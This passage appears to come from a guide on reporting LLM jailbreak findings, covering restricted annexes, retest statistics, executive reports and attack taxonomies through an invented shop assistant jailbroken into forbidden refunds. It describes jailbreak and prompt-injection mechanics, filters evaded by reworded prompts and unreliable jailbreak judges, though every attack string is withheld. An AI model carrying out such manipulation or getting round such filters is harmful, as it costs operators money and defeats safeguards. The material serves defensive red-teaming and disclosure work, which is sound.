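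They published an overall grade for each model and the resilience gap, which is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share under attack. The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points across the eight models. They also published the scoring rubric, the rules for deciding what counted as a violation, and the measured error rates of the automated judge. They pooled the results for each kind of harm and each category of attack across the models.

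Maple and colleagues withheld the identity of the attacks, the altered prompts, the code and the record of which attack went with which request, along with the judge's component models, prompts and cutoffs. They did so to prevent misuse, and also because developers could train their models on known test prompts, or tune them to score well with a known judge, without making the models any safer. They therefore think developers should learn the general way in which a model fails but not see the test prompts.

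A private red team can't withhold a working jailbreak prompt from engineers, because they usually need it to reproduce the failure. But it can give them the original prompt and keep a few reworded versions for the retest, to catch a fix that blocks only the original wording.

MLCommons keeps the full evidence for each model in a controlled store, including the attacks, prompts, responses, human annotations and scores. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine it under controlled conditions, so outsiders don't have to rely only on the organisation's word. So far, Maple and colleagues report a review by a member organisation, which checked how MLCommons had implemented the attacks. This review is useful, but a member is less independent than an outside auditor.

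Because publication is irreversible, they judged each kind of harm by the severity, scale and reversibility of its worst realistic case. They asked whether the content had any lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers were short of information or of materials. A written answer helps attackers who lack only information more than those who lack only materials.

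Findings about weapons capable of mass harm scored poorly on several of these tests. The worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialist knowledge is part of what holds attackers back. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed on this subject than combined results for all the models. An attacker could use a table showing which model's safeguards fail most often to decide where to start.

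MLCommons examined child sexual exploitation just as closely, because it was the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, but reached a different decision about the results. Child-safety experts said that figures for each model would help organisations that respond to this abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in later releases. The prompts and responses stay private. A team can therefore keep harmful outputs private and still publish how often a model produces them.

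At a member's suggestion, MLCommons made a margin of error a condition of publishing a model's results for any single kind of harm. Version 1.0 couldn't meet this condition, partly because the judge answered only yes or no, so any margin would have covered only chance variation in the sample. The sample was also small. With 24 requests and one answer to each, a single changed answer would move a model's score without an attack by about four percentage points. MLCommons therefore withheld the model-by-model figures for every kind of harm, including those where publication posed little danger.

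Other testers have made different choices. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private but publishes how well 54 named models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 it gave Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance of failing within one attempt on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological ones. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI explained that it ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

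The difference may come partly from what the testers measured. MLCommons tested only downloadable models, while Gray Swan's tracker includes hosted ones whose developers can respond to a bad result. Naming the weakest model puts pressure on its developer and helps customers choose, but it also shows attackers which model to target. The case for naming a hosted model is fairly good if its developer is actively repairing it. MLCommons' caution seems better founded when the model is downloadable and the weapon could kill thousands, because the pressure can improve only the next version.

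### Where grades mislead

A vendor that grades its own jailbreaks has a stake in the grade. Resilient Cyber compares this to software companies keeping their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to run the scale. The critic discloses a stake too, as a founding member of OWASP's rival system, AIVSS. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members of AIVSS, so moving the work there would reduce the vendors' influence but not remove it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* objects more broadly that Anthropic is trying to write rules for the whole industry.

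Anthropic's floor gives some protection because nobody can lower the final grade after the points are awarded, but a grader can still be lenient when awarding them. Capability gain is the axis most exposed to this leniency, because its score depends on which other tools the grader chooses for comparison, and a zero there ends the assessment. The tester should grade the finding before seeing the vendor's grade, write a sentence of reasoning for each axis, and name the comparison tools. If the two grades differ, the report should give both.

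People can also apply a cyber scale to harms it wasn't built for. Anthropic puts fraud without malware outside the scope of the cyber safeguards it published alongside CJS. The shop's refund string gives an attacker no new hacking ability, so a grader might well score its capability gain at zero and file it as informational while the shop loses money every hour. A jailbreak that encourages a user to harm themselves would get no higher a grade. In *rethinking cvss scoring systems amidst ai safety and security*, the bug bounty company Intigriti similarly argues that CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 scale for software flaws, often suits technical flaws in AI systems, but that findings about harm to users need grades based on the type of harm, the people affected and their real exposure.

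Some tests do measure other harms directly. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, part of a bounty programme for AI flaws, scores answers about anthrax by how much weaponization content they contain, and a submission needs at least 70% to pass. Very few people should see an answer that passes, so anyone using such a test needs to arrange for a custodian before running it.

Even within cybersecurity, the same jailbreak can matter a great deal in one product and hardly at all in another. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft advises judging an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the technique alone. Resilient Cyber criticises the CJS criteria for leaving out what the jailbroken model can access and do. The refund string costs the shop money because the assistant can make payments. If the assistant could only answer questions, the same string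 would produce only a promise of a refund. A red team should therefore grade the jailbreak and the product separately, and use the higher grade to decide who gets the string.

Software security shows the risk of treating a severity score as a decision. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced deadlines based on those scores with a method that gives more weight to circumstances.

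Finally, teams forget to revise their grades. A grade can fall because of a repair or because ordinary tools catch up, as they did with Log4Shell. If nobody records the change, an obsolete string stays unavailable to people who could learn from it, and staff may take the restrictions less seriously. But a repair changes only the string's grade, so the custodian should still keep any weapon-making instructions.

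After a jailbreak prompt leaks, the team has to act much faster. Its discoverability score may rise from zero to the maximum in an afternoon, and a team still using the old grade will treat the fix as routine while strangers use the prompt. The team should regrade the finding the same day, tell the developer, and consider giving the prompt to more defenders, such as whoever maintains the filters.

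## Writing the restricted technical annex

A good restricted annex lets an engineer who has never spoken to the tester get the same result. Suppose the tester got refunds in 26 of 40 conversations (65%). When one of the shop's engineers runs the same prompt in 20 new conversations on a test copy of the assistant, it gives refunds in only 7 (35%).

Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in twenty, so something may have changed between the two runs. The model's developer may have updated the model, or the shop may have edited the assistant's instructions. The tester wrote down only the assistant's name, so nobody can check. The engineer kept full records of the second run, so the annex should use that one.

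### The fields of the annex

| Field | Entry for the refund finding | What the engineers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding number | SHOP-014 | The link to files stored elsewhere |
| Model and version | Larch 3, build 0912 (an invented model); assistant release 31 | Any way to tell whether an update changed the result |
| System instructions | Exact text, version 12 | The context in which the prompt worked |
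| Settings | Temperature 0.7; refund tool on; new conversation for each attempt | The conditions of the test |
| Date and time | 9 November 2026, 14:10 to 15:25 UTC | A way to find the run in the logs |
| Attack string | Reference to a separate text file holding [ATTACK STRING WITHHELD] | Any chance of repeating the test |
| Attempts and successes | 7 of 20, with the number of attempts fixed in advance | A rate to compare with the retest |
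| Plain request | 0 of 20 | Evidence that the prompt caused the refunds |
| Scoring rule | The payment log shows a refund on an order more than thirty days old | Agreement on what counts as a success |
| Affected safeguards | Refund rule in the system instructions; no date check in the payment code | A place to start the repair |
| Proposed fix | Check the purchase date in the payment code | A suggestion they could do without |
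| Retest | Who ran it, when, on which version, with which wordings, and the result | Grounds for closing the finding |

A product name doesn't reliably identify a model's version, because a developer can update a hosted model and keep the name. A tester who sees only a public chat page may have no way to learn the version. In that case, the exact time of the test is the next best detail to record, since the developer can look up which version was running.

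System instructions are the standing text that the shop gives the model before a customer types anything. Two shops that rent the same model can get different results because their instructions differ. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats these instructions as part of the system's configuration, along with the temperature (how random the word choice is) and the maximum response length. If the instructions contain trade secrets, the shop can write a shorter set for outsiders, provided the jailbreak prompt still works with it.

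Results are less consistent at higher temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying 7.8% of the time at a temperature of zero and 19.4% at 1.0. If the shop's customers use the assistant at 0.7, testing at zero gives steadier results but doesn't measure the assistant as customers use it.

The attack string should be in a plain text file. Testers often paste a screenshot instead because it looks like proof, but the engineer then has to retype the prompt, and one changed character or lost line break may be enough to stop it working. A screenshot may also crop out earlier messages in the conversation. Word processors introduce smaller errors when they replace straight quotation marks with curly ones. If the attack takes several messages, the file should include all of them in order, with a number identifying the conversation.

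The plain request checks whether the attack string causes the payouts. The engineer asks politely for a late refund, without the string, in another 20 conversations. If the assistant had also paid out in 7 of those, the problem would be a careless assistant rather than a jailbreak. This mistake is easy to make. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model at a very high temperature, trying each one 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

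The scoring rule defines exactly what counts as a success. For the shop it is a payment, so an assistant that promises a refund but doesn't send one has not failed by this rule. Text is harder to score. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored the same kind of attack in two ways, and its average success rate was 96.0% when software matched keywords but 2.7% when a language model applied stricter instructions. Readers can barely use either number unless the annex also gives the scoring rule.

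The annex can omit the proposed fix and the list of affected safeguards. An engineer can reproduce the refunds without them, and an outside tester often has to guess at both. If the tester knows which safeguard failed, the annex should still name it, because this saves time. The finding number matters only if the files are stored separately, as they should be. Testers should leave out how they found the prompt, including failed drafts, because this doesn't help anyone reproduce the result and could teach a reader to write another prompt.

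### Formats already in use

In 2025, 34 authors proposed a standard AI flaw report, a form for people who find a problem in someone else's model. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe its main contents: the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend statistics on how often the bad output appears. The form fills in some fields automatically and leaves others optional, which should help because a tester with twenty findings won't complete a long form for each one.

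The policy field is a useful addition to the shop's annex if the report goes to the model's developer. A late refund breaks the shop's policy but possibly none of the developer's, and the developer will want to know that before deciding whose problem it is. The form's main purpose, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), is to make flaws easier to reproduce and sort. Longpre and Appel also want a coordination centre to pass reports to every affected company. The attack string shouldn't go in the description box of a form shared that widely. The tester can describe the attack pattern there and attach the string separately for the people who will run it.

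*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) splits the evidence from a study of commercial language models into two sets. The public set has the test protocol, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, definitions of the measures, summary figures and notes on what Schwarz removed. The restricted set has the full transcripts and a list matching models to providers. It goes to the affected providers, so that they can fix the flaws and test the fixes, and to peer reviewers under confidentiality, and neither group may pass it on.

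Much of what an engineer needs is therefore in the public set. Schwarz ran 50 or 100 trials per model in each experiment, began a new session for each trial, fixed the scoring rules beforehand and published every count with its margin of error. None of that helps an attacker much. The shop could do the same and restrict only the string, the transcripts and perhaps its system instructions. The notes on removals are also worth copying, because without them a reader who finds a gap will wonder whether the tester forgot something. The list of providers seems less necessary, since the public version names the models.

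OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) has a shorter list, in which each finding should document the test case, the evidence, the impact and specific recommendations for repair. The guide also advises testers to repeat each prompt, change it slightly to see how fragile the result is, and decide on a threshold for calling it a weakness. In its example, the tester should flag a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts as potentially vulnerable. That is reasonable for deciding whether to investigate, but a tester who stops at the first success will tend to overstate the success rate. The count in the annex should come from a fresh run whose length the tester chose in advance.

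OWASP has since released a longer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, says the manual includes reproducible scoring and pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The manual was open for public comment in July 2026, so the details may change.

There is no international standard to follow yet. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025) is meant to cover red teaming, including how to document and report findings, but it entered the work programme only in April 2025. The German standards body DIN's page on the project, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), still lists its document number as planned.

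### Keeping the string away from the output

Schwarz's restricted set stores prompts and responses together, as most testing software does. A team that stores them separately can give each to fewer people, since engineers rarely need the old response and someone assessing the severity of the finding may not need to run the attack. A thief who gets both also learns more than from either alone, because the response shows that the prompt works and what it produces.

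The annex can hold two references, one to the file with the jailbreak string and one to the file with the model's output, each with its own list of permitted readers. The same finding number links the two. Transcripts contain both the string and the output, so the tester has to split them before filing anything.

The annex should include only as much of the model's output as is needed to prove the finding. For the refund, one line from the payment log showing the amount and the age of the order is enough. The customer's name, address and card number should be left out, even if the customer is a tester with an invented name, because the next finding may involve a real customer. For dangerous instructions, the tester can often include just a short extract showing that the model had begun to comply, along with a qualified reviewer's judgement of the rest.

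When models produced something close to working code, Schwarz replaced the system calls, file paths and password locations with placeholders but kept the order of the steps. Readers can still see that the model went well past a general discussion. However, a competent programmer might fill some of the gaps, and in a field where the order itself is sensitive, the tester would have to remove that too.

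A safer way to keep less text is to set a low limit on the length of the model's responses. This limit is one of the settings, so it has to stay the same in the retest. Chouldechova and colleagues mention earlier work in which measured success rates fell as responses got longer, plausibly because the judge made different mistakes on long text. If the engineers test with a limit of 50 words before the repair and 500 after it, part of any improvement could come from the judge rather than the repair.

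Sometimes the tester can avoid dangerous output by using a harmless request. The shop's engineer can easily do this by creating a fake order in a test copy of the shop, so the assistant refunds money that doesn't exist. For a general-purpose model, the tester could add a rule against discussing, say, lemon cake, and see whether the jailbreak prompt gets the model to break it.

The lemon cake test works only if the same safeguard protects both subjects. It can show that a prompt makes a model ignore its operator's instructions, but not that the prompt gets past a filter trained to recognise questions about nerve agents, because a question about cake wouldn't trigger that filter anyway. It also can't show whether the model knows enough about nerve agents to be dangerous. To test either, somebody has to use a real request under the custodian's control and keep as little of the answer as possible.

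Testers also have to disclose what they substituted. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of "harmful" requests and found that some were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests on political activity. The published study had nevertheless reported the high success rate on this set as evidence that the models broke that policy. An annex that uses a stand-in should name it beside the result and make no claim about the dangerous request.

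### What 7 successes in 20 attempts means

If the engineer ran another 20 conversations, the assistant would probably not pay out in exactly 7 of them. The annex should therefore give a range of plausible rates as well as the 35%.

The usual textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives about 14% to 56%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method is unreliable for small tests of language models. In the paper's simulations, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 attempts. If no attempt succeeds, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the test proved the attack never works.

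They recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reaches the same choice for tests with a yes-or-no result. The Wilson method pulls the centre of the range towards 50%, and the pull is stronger when there are fewer attempts. With an observed rate p of 0.35, n = 20 attempts and z = 1.96, the calculation is:

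- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = (0.35 + 0.096) ÷ 1.192 = 0.374
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.230 ÷ 1.192 = 0.193

The interval runs from 0.374 − 0.193 to 0.374 + 0.193, or about 18% to 57%. If the engineer repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals made this way would contain the true rate.

That is a wide range, but the exact rate hardly matters to the shop because a customer can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A customer who tries five times has an 88% chance of getting the money if p is 35%, and a 63% chance if p is 18%, the bottom of the range. The shop should fix the assistant in either case, and 200 more conversations would not change that.

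The same formula shows why the annex has to define what it counts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The paper's attack got 392 attempts at each request and needed only one success, while the rival got a single attempt. A prompt that works once in a hundred attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. For the refund finding, "7 of 20" means the prompt worked in 7 of 20 separate conversations, with one attempt in each.

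A single run can mislead both the tester and the engineer who receives the finding. If a tester tries a hundred prompts once each and reports the one that worked, it may never work again. Because the prompt was chosen for that success, the count should exclude the attempt that led to the discovery. An engineer who tries the refund prompt once has a 65% chance of seeing it fail, and may send the finding back as impossible to reproduce.

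### When to close the finding

The shop's engineers don't apply the proposed fix at first. Instead, they add a filter that looks for such attempts, run the prompt in 20 new conversations, and get no refunds.

The filter almost certainly had an effect. If it had made no difference, the chance that all seven successes would fall in the first 20 of the 40 conversations would be about 0.4%. But the retest's 0 successes in 20 conversations are still compatible with an attack that works about one time in seven. If the prompt still worked with probability p, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^20, and the largest p for which that chance is at least 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%.

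| Attempts with no success | Highest rate still plausible (one-sided 95% bound) | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

*The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples for each prompt, after finding that a single sample misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Three may be enough to label thousands of prompts in a benchmark, where errors on individual prompts matter less, but they are far too few to show that the shop has repaired its assistant.

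The number of clean attempts the shop needs depends on how much harm a success does and how often one person can try. If a late refund costs £15 and the shop blocks an account after two refusals, a bound of 5% may be good enough, and the 59 conversations it requires are easy to run automatically. If the prompt produced something that could kill people, even 299 clean attempts would leave too much doubt to close the finding on that evidence alone.

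The bound also holds only if the scoring is accurate. A payment log is about as reliable as scoring gets, but a language model that judges text can miss successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked three such judges against human labels and found that they caught between 6% and 65% of the responses that people had marked as harmful. With the 65% judge, the upper bound after 20 attempts with no recorded successes would be about 21% instead of 14%. With the 6% judge, the same result would not rule out any success rate, because the judge might well miss all 20 successes even if the attack worked every time.

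Putting innocent framing around unchanged harmful text also reversed those judges' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time, and an opening sentence of refusal accounted for much of this. A repair that only teaches a model to apologise before it answers could therefore look like a complete success. A person should read at least some of the responses from any clean retest.

The shop can avoid most of this arithmetic by putting the date check in the payment code, as the annex proposed. An engineer can read that code and test it with orders that are 29, 30, 31 and 90 days old. The code gives the same answer each time, so the engineer doesn't need 299 attempts. The assistant may keep promising refunds, which will annoy customers, but the shop can close the finding about lost money and open a less urgent one about false promises.

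The retest should include customers who deserve a refund as well. A filter that blocks every refund would also score 0 of 20.

### Fixes that block only the recorded wording

All 20 clean conversations used the prompt exactly as the annex records it. Suppose the tester has held back four reworded versions and now runs each in 20 conversations. Three never work, but the fourth gets a refund 6 times. The filter blocks the wording in the annex and the versions closest to it, but the weakness is still there.

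The annex should give a separate count for each wording, and the wording with the highest success rate should decide whether the finding stays open. The combined result of 6 successes in 100 attempts looks like a great improvement on 35%, but an attacker who happens on the fourth wording will succeed about 30% of the time and has no reason to use the others. The 100 attempts are also not independent, since conversations that use the same wording tend to go the same way. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals which ignored this kind of grouping were unreliable in small tests.

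The engineers will need the fourth wording to improve the filter, so the tester can't reuse it as an unseen test and has to write a replacement. This can go on for several rounds. If each round turns up another wording that works, the shop has learned that a filter won't solve the problem and can stop paying for better ones.

A closed finding can also recur. A new model build or an edit to the system instructions may undo a repair that depended on the old version, so the retest field should list the changes that require another test. According to NeuralTrust, the OWASP manual advises teams to turn successful attacks into automatic tests that run whenever the software changes. This is good practice, but such tests usually sit in a repository that every programmer in the company can open. The test should therefore fetch the jailbreak prompt from the restricted file when it runs, and log only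 the number of successes.

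## Writing an executive report that contains nothing to copy

The shop's directors have to decide whether the assistant should keep paying refunds while the engineers repair it. They need enough facts to decide sensibly, but they don't need the annex. The writer should also assume that somebody will forward the report to the directors' deputies, lawyers or insurers.

### What the board needs

The entry for each finding should answer eight questions:

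- Which system has the flaw, under the name the directors use for it?
- What does an attacker gain?
- How often did the attack work, and out of how many attempts?
- Who stands to lose, and how much?
- Has anyone fixed it, and did a retest confirm the repair?
- What could still go wrong?
- Who owns the repair?
- What does the board have to decide, and by when?

Some templates cover only the first half of this list. Redfox Cybersecurity, a company that tests AI applications, offers an executive summary template with blanks for the number of findings at each severity, the worst finding and its effect on the business. It has no blank for the success rate, the owner or the decision, so a board could read the summary and still not know what to do. The Dutch central bank's template for tests of financial firms is better in this respect because it asks firms to present the main observations together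 with the proposed repairs (DNB, 2026).

Testers often describe what an attacker gains as an effect on the model, but directors need to know the effect on the business. *Reporting and Communication*, a chapter of cph-sec's online red-teaming handbook, describes an HR assistant that a user jailbroke into promising a $50,000 raise. This was first reported as a low-severity text glitch, and contesting the promise later cost $15,000 in legal fees. The handbook doesn't name the company, so the story may be an illustration, but the mistake is plausible.

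The report should give the number of attempts as well as the percentage, as in "7 of 20 (35%)", because a director who reads only "35%" may picture hundreds of tests. The writer also has to know what the testing software counts. According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*, that company's tool runs each prompt several times but counts at most one success per prompt. Its overall success rate is therefore the share of prompts that worked at least once, and it doesn't show how reliably each one worked.

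A price can be easier to understand than a percentage. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject tested. For the two strongest models, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000. Directors can compare these amounts without seeing a prompt, but the figures apply only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools. The shop's executive report can similarly state that the attack costs a customer nothing and takes no technical skill.

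Boards should also hear about the test's limits. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), which covers simulated attacks on financial firms, asks testers to write a plain-language summary for the board that includes the attacks that failed, the firm's strengths, and any help the firm gave testers who were stuck. If the shop gave its tester a copy of the assistant's instructions, the directors should know, because a real customer wouldn't have one. The full report must also state how skilled an attacker had to be, since a test that imitates a hostile state may succeed with methods an intermediate hacker could manage. cph-sec would add what the testers didn't cover. The shop's tester looked only at refunds, so the finding doesn't show whether the assistant protects customers' addresses.

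### When a description is as good as the string

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) describes a separate summary for senior managers and authorities. The summary must leave out detailed technical information about weaknesses but include enough detail to demonstrate the key findings, as well as the attack paths and techniques the testers used. Including the paths and techniques is probably safe for a bank, because knowing that an attacker went from an email account to a payment server doesn't give a reader access to either.

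A jailbreak is often made of ordinary language, so a full account of what the message claimed, what it asked for and in what order nearly reproduces it. Software can also help a reader rebuild an attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automatically rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, eight of them from the text of the original papers alone. Such papers often print prompt templates, so this doesn't prove that a description would have been enough.

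Details in an executive report can save a thief most of the work of finding a jailbreak, even if the report doesn't quote any of the prompt. Suppose a thief can think of 200 approaches, only one of which works, and needs five minutes to try each. Finding the right one takes more than eight hours on average. If the report rules out all but four, it takes about 12 minutes.

Maple and colleagues suggest asking whether information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. A writer can ask this about each sentence. "The assistant gives a customer's words the same authority as the shop's policy" documents the weakness. If the report also states which claim the assistant believed, the thief has less to guess, and the directors don't need that detail to decide.

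Writers can easily overlook what a description of the repair reveals. "The filter now blocks messages containing [PHRASE WITHHELD]" would reveal part of the prompt and show an attacker what to avoid. "The payment code will check the purchase date" reveals only that the code doesn't check it yet. Readers can also combine details from several reports, if one names the feature, the next describes the message and a third explains the filter. The writer should therefore read the draft alongside earlier reports on the same finding.

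### Removing what a reader could copy

A working prompt can reach the board without anyone deciding to send it. Palo Alto Networks' tool produces a PDF for executives with a section on successful attacks that includes the prompts and responses. The company's *AI Red Teaming Executive Reports* recommends the PDF format for email and board presentations. A team with such a tool should copy the figures it needs into a new document and share the PDF only with people who are allowed to see the annex.

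The following procedure works for any report.

1. Replace the attack string with its pattern. Begin with a blank document, because it is easy to miss something when cutting down the annex. Check titles and file names too, since a tester may have named the finding after a phrase in the prompt.
2. Take out screenshots and excerpts of the model's output. A screenshot of a conversation usually shows the prompt, and the model's reply may repeat it. Cropping isn't reliable, because office software can keep the hidden part of a picture. A black box drawn over text in a PDF may leave the text underneath.
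3. Check the file for text that doesn't appear on the page. It may be in comments, tracked changes, speaker notes, picture descriptions or the document's properties. A chart pasted from a spreadsheet can bring the whole workbook with it, including a column of prompts.
4. Replace links to tickets, shared folders and chat threads with the finding number. A director may have access to more systems than anyone remembers. Check links to published reports as well. FAR.AI's announcement contains no prompts, for example, but it directs readers to a technical report with excerpts from real jailbreaks.
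5. Ask someone who already holds the string to search the finished file for short runs of words from it. They should search the exact copy that the directors will receive.
6. Give that copy to a tester who hasn't seen the string, and ask whether the text would let them rebuild it.

The last step catches paraphrases, which a search can't. The tester writes down what they think the prompt contained, and someone with access to the actual prompt compares the two. If the guess is close, the writer has to remove whatever led to it. The tester can't judge the next draft fairly, so a small team may have to borrow someone from another department to test it.

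For a finding like the refund, the tester can also try the guess on a test copy of the assistant. A success may not mean the report gave too much away, because the tester might have succeeded without it, just as Li and colleagues' testers broke a model without a report. For comparison, a second tester can try knowing only the name of the system and the forbidden result. If only the tester with the report succeeds, the writer should cut more detail, even though one pair of testers is weak evidence. If the finding concerns weapons, nobody should try the guess, because a success would create another dangerous prompt and probably a dangerous answer.

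### The refund finding in three versions

By the time the shop's board meets, the filter has failed against one of the reworded prompts, and the engineers have agreed to add the date check. A first draft of the entry reads:

> On 9 November a tester told the assistant that [CLAIM WITHHELD] and asked it to [REQUEST WITHHELD]. It replied "[OUTPUT WITHHELD]" and paid the refund. [SCREENSHOT WITHHELD] Engineers have blocked messages containing [PHRASE WITHHELD], but [ALTERNATIVE WITHHELD] still works. See [TICKET LINK WITHHELD].

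Once the blanks are filled in, a customer could follow this draft step by step. The sentence about the filter is the worst because it explains how to get past the repair. The draft also omits how often the attack works, what it could cost and what directors should do about it.

A nervous editor then cuts it down:

> Testing found a high-severity weakness that may leave one of the shop's AI systems open to manipulation. The team has taken steps to reduce the risk and will keep monitoring it.

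This is safe to forward but too vague to act on. Directors can't tell from it whether the shop might lose money or customers' data, or whether the attack worked once or every time. "Taken steps" also hides the filter's failure.

The third version is longer than either:

> The website's chat assistant pays refunds that shop policy forbids (finding SHOP-014). A customer with no technical skill can type a message that gets the assistant to refund an order more than thirty days old. The message worked in 7 of 20 test conversations (plausible range 18% to 57%), and a customer can keep trying. A polite request without it failed in all 20 attempts. About 40,000 past orders are old enough, at an average of £15 each, so the most the shop could lose is about £600,000. The payment log shows no such refunds to real customers so far. The test didn't cover customers' data. The flaw is still open. A filter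 stopped the original message, but a reworded one worked in 6 of 20 conversations. The head of payments will add a check of the purchase date to the payment code by 4 December. After that, the assistant may still promise late refunds but won't be able to pay them. The decision for today is whether to switch off the assistant's refunds until the check is in place, as the red team recommends. Staff would handle refunds by hand, at about £900 a week.

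The title now names the system and the result. "A message that persuades the assistant" replaces the claim, the request and the screenshot, and the finding number replaces the link. The counts replace "high-severity". The failed polite requests show that the assistant doesn't grant late refunds to everyone who asks. The £600,000 is an upper limit rather than a forecast, so the entry also reports that no real customer has yet got a late refund this way.

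The entry describes the lasting fix by what the payment code will check, and leaves out what the filter looks for. It includes the fact that a reworded message still works. This might encourage a thief to try a few, but without it the directors might think the filter had solved the problem. They can also work out that switching off refunds pays for itself if it prevents 60 late refunds a week, a number that one popular forum post could easily cause.

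A stranger can still learn from this version that the assistant can be talked into late refunds. If a manager has the authority, the safest course is to switch off the refunds before the report goes out and ask the board to confirm the decision.

### Naming the pattern

The description "a message that persuades the assistant" is enough for one finding. A board that sees twenty findings a year will also want to know whether the same problem keeps coming back, so the reports need to name problems consistently. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

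MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes how the catalogue numbers each technique and divides some of them further. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, with direct and indirect forms. The refund attack is probably direct, because the customer types the message, while the scam email that Bullwinkel and colleagues described is indirect. Directors need this distinction to know whether to worry about their own customers or about any stranger who can send the company a document. But "direct prompt injection" covers so many of the things a hostile customer might type that ten findings with that label could each need a different repair.

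OWASP lists the main risks in products built around language models, which insidejob's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) calls application-layer risks. One category is excessive agency, where a product gives its model more power to act than it should. Redfox Cybersecurity uses this term in a sample finding about unauthorised tool calls. The term suits the refund finding well, perhaps better than "prompt injection", because it points readers to the payment code, where the shop can make a lasting repair. It also gives a thief no clue about the wording of the message.

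MLCommons has a finer taxonomy, which sorts jailbreaks by how the message manipulates the model (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*). It has four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and each prompt belongs to exactly one mechanism. The paper describes the mechanisms' structure but avoids printing complete templates.

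A tester can record the mechanism in the annex and give only the category in the executive report. Directors could then see, for instance, that three of the year's five jailbreaks came from the same category and that last spring's filter hasn't dealt with it. Maple and colleagues wrote the executive summary of the MLCommons benchmark at about this level. They report that role-play, templates and wrappers were among the most effective kinds of attack, but show none of the prompts.

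The finer taxonomy has large gaps, mostly by design. It leaves out attacks spread over several messages, attacks that work across languages, and instructions hidden in documents the system reads. The scam email therefore has no category, and the refund attack would have none either if it had taken two messages. The tester should then describe the pattern in plain words instead of forcing it into the nearest category. Maple and colleagues consider governance frameworks too abstract for comparing mechanisms but valuable for audits and risk analysis. That abstraction is usually acceptable in a board's risk register, as long as nobody assumes that two findings with the same label have the same cause.

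Attack labels don't measure harm. A prompt that gets a rude poem out of the assistant could belong to the same category as one that gets money out of it, so the executive report should state the consequence first and then the label. It should also briefly define its terms, because experts use them differently. Willison (2024), for example, criticised a 106-page report on attacks against machine-learning models for treating jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Catalogues of attack labels also change, so the executive report should give the version it used.

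A label can also make a test look more thorough than it was. Redfox's template lists the OWASP and MITRE catalogues as part of its method, but a board can't tell from that how much of either the testers covered. MLCommons similarly complains that informal collections of attacks make claims about coverage hard to justify to auditors and regulators. A board would learn much more from a statement like "The tests covered five of the eight categories."

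Finally, anyone can look up a label used in the report. MITRE (2026) describes playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and plans to release some of its code publicly. A reader of the shop's report might find that material, but it wouldn't show which wording works on the shop's assistant.

### Payloads in the same document

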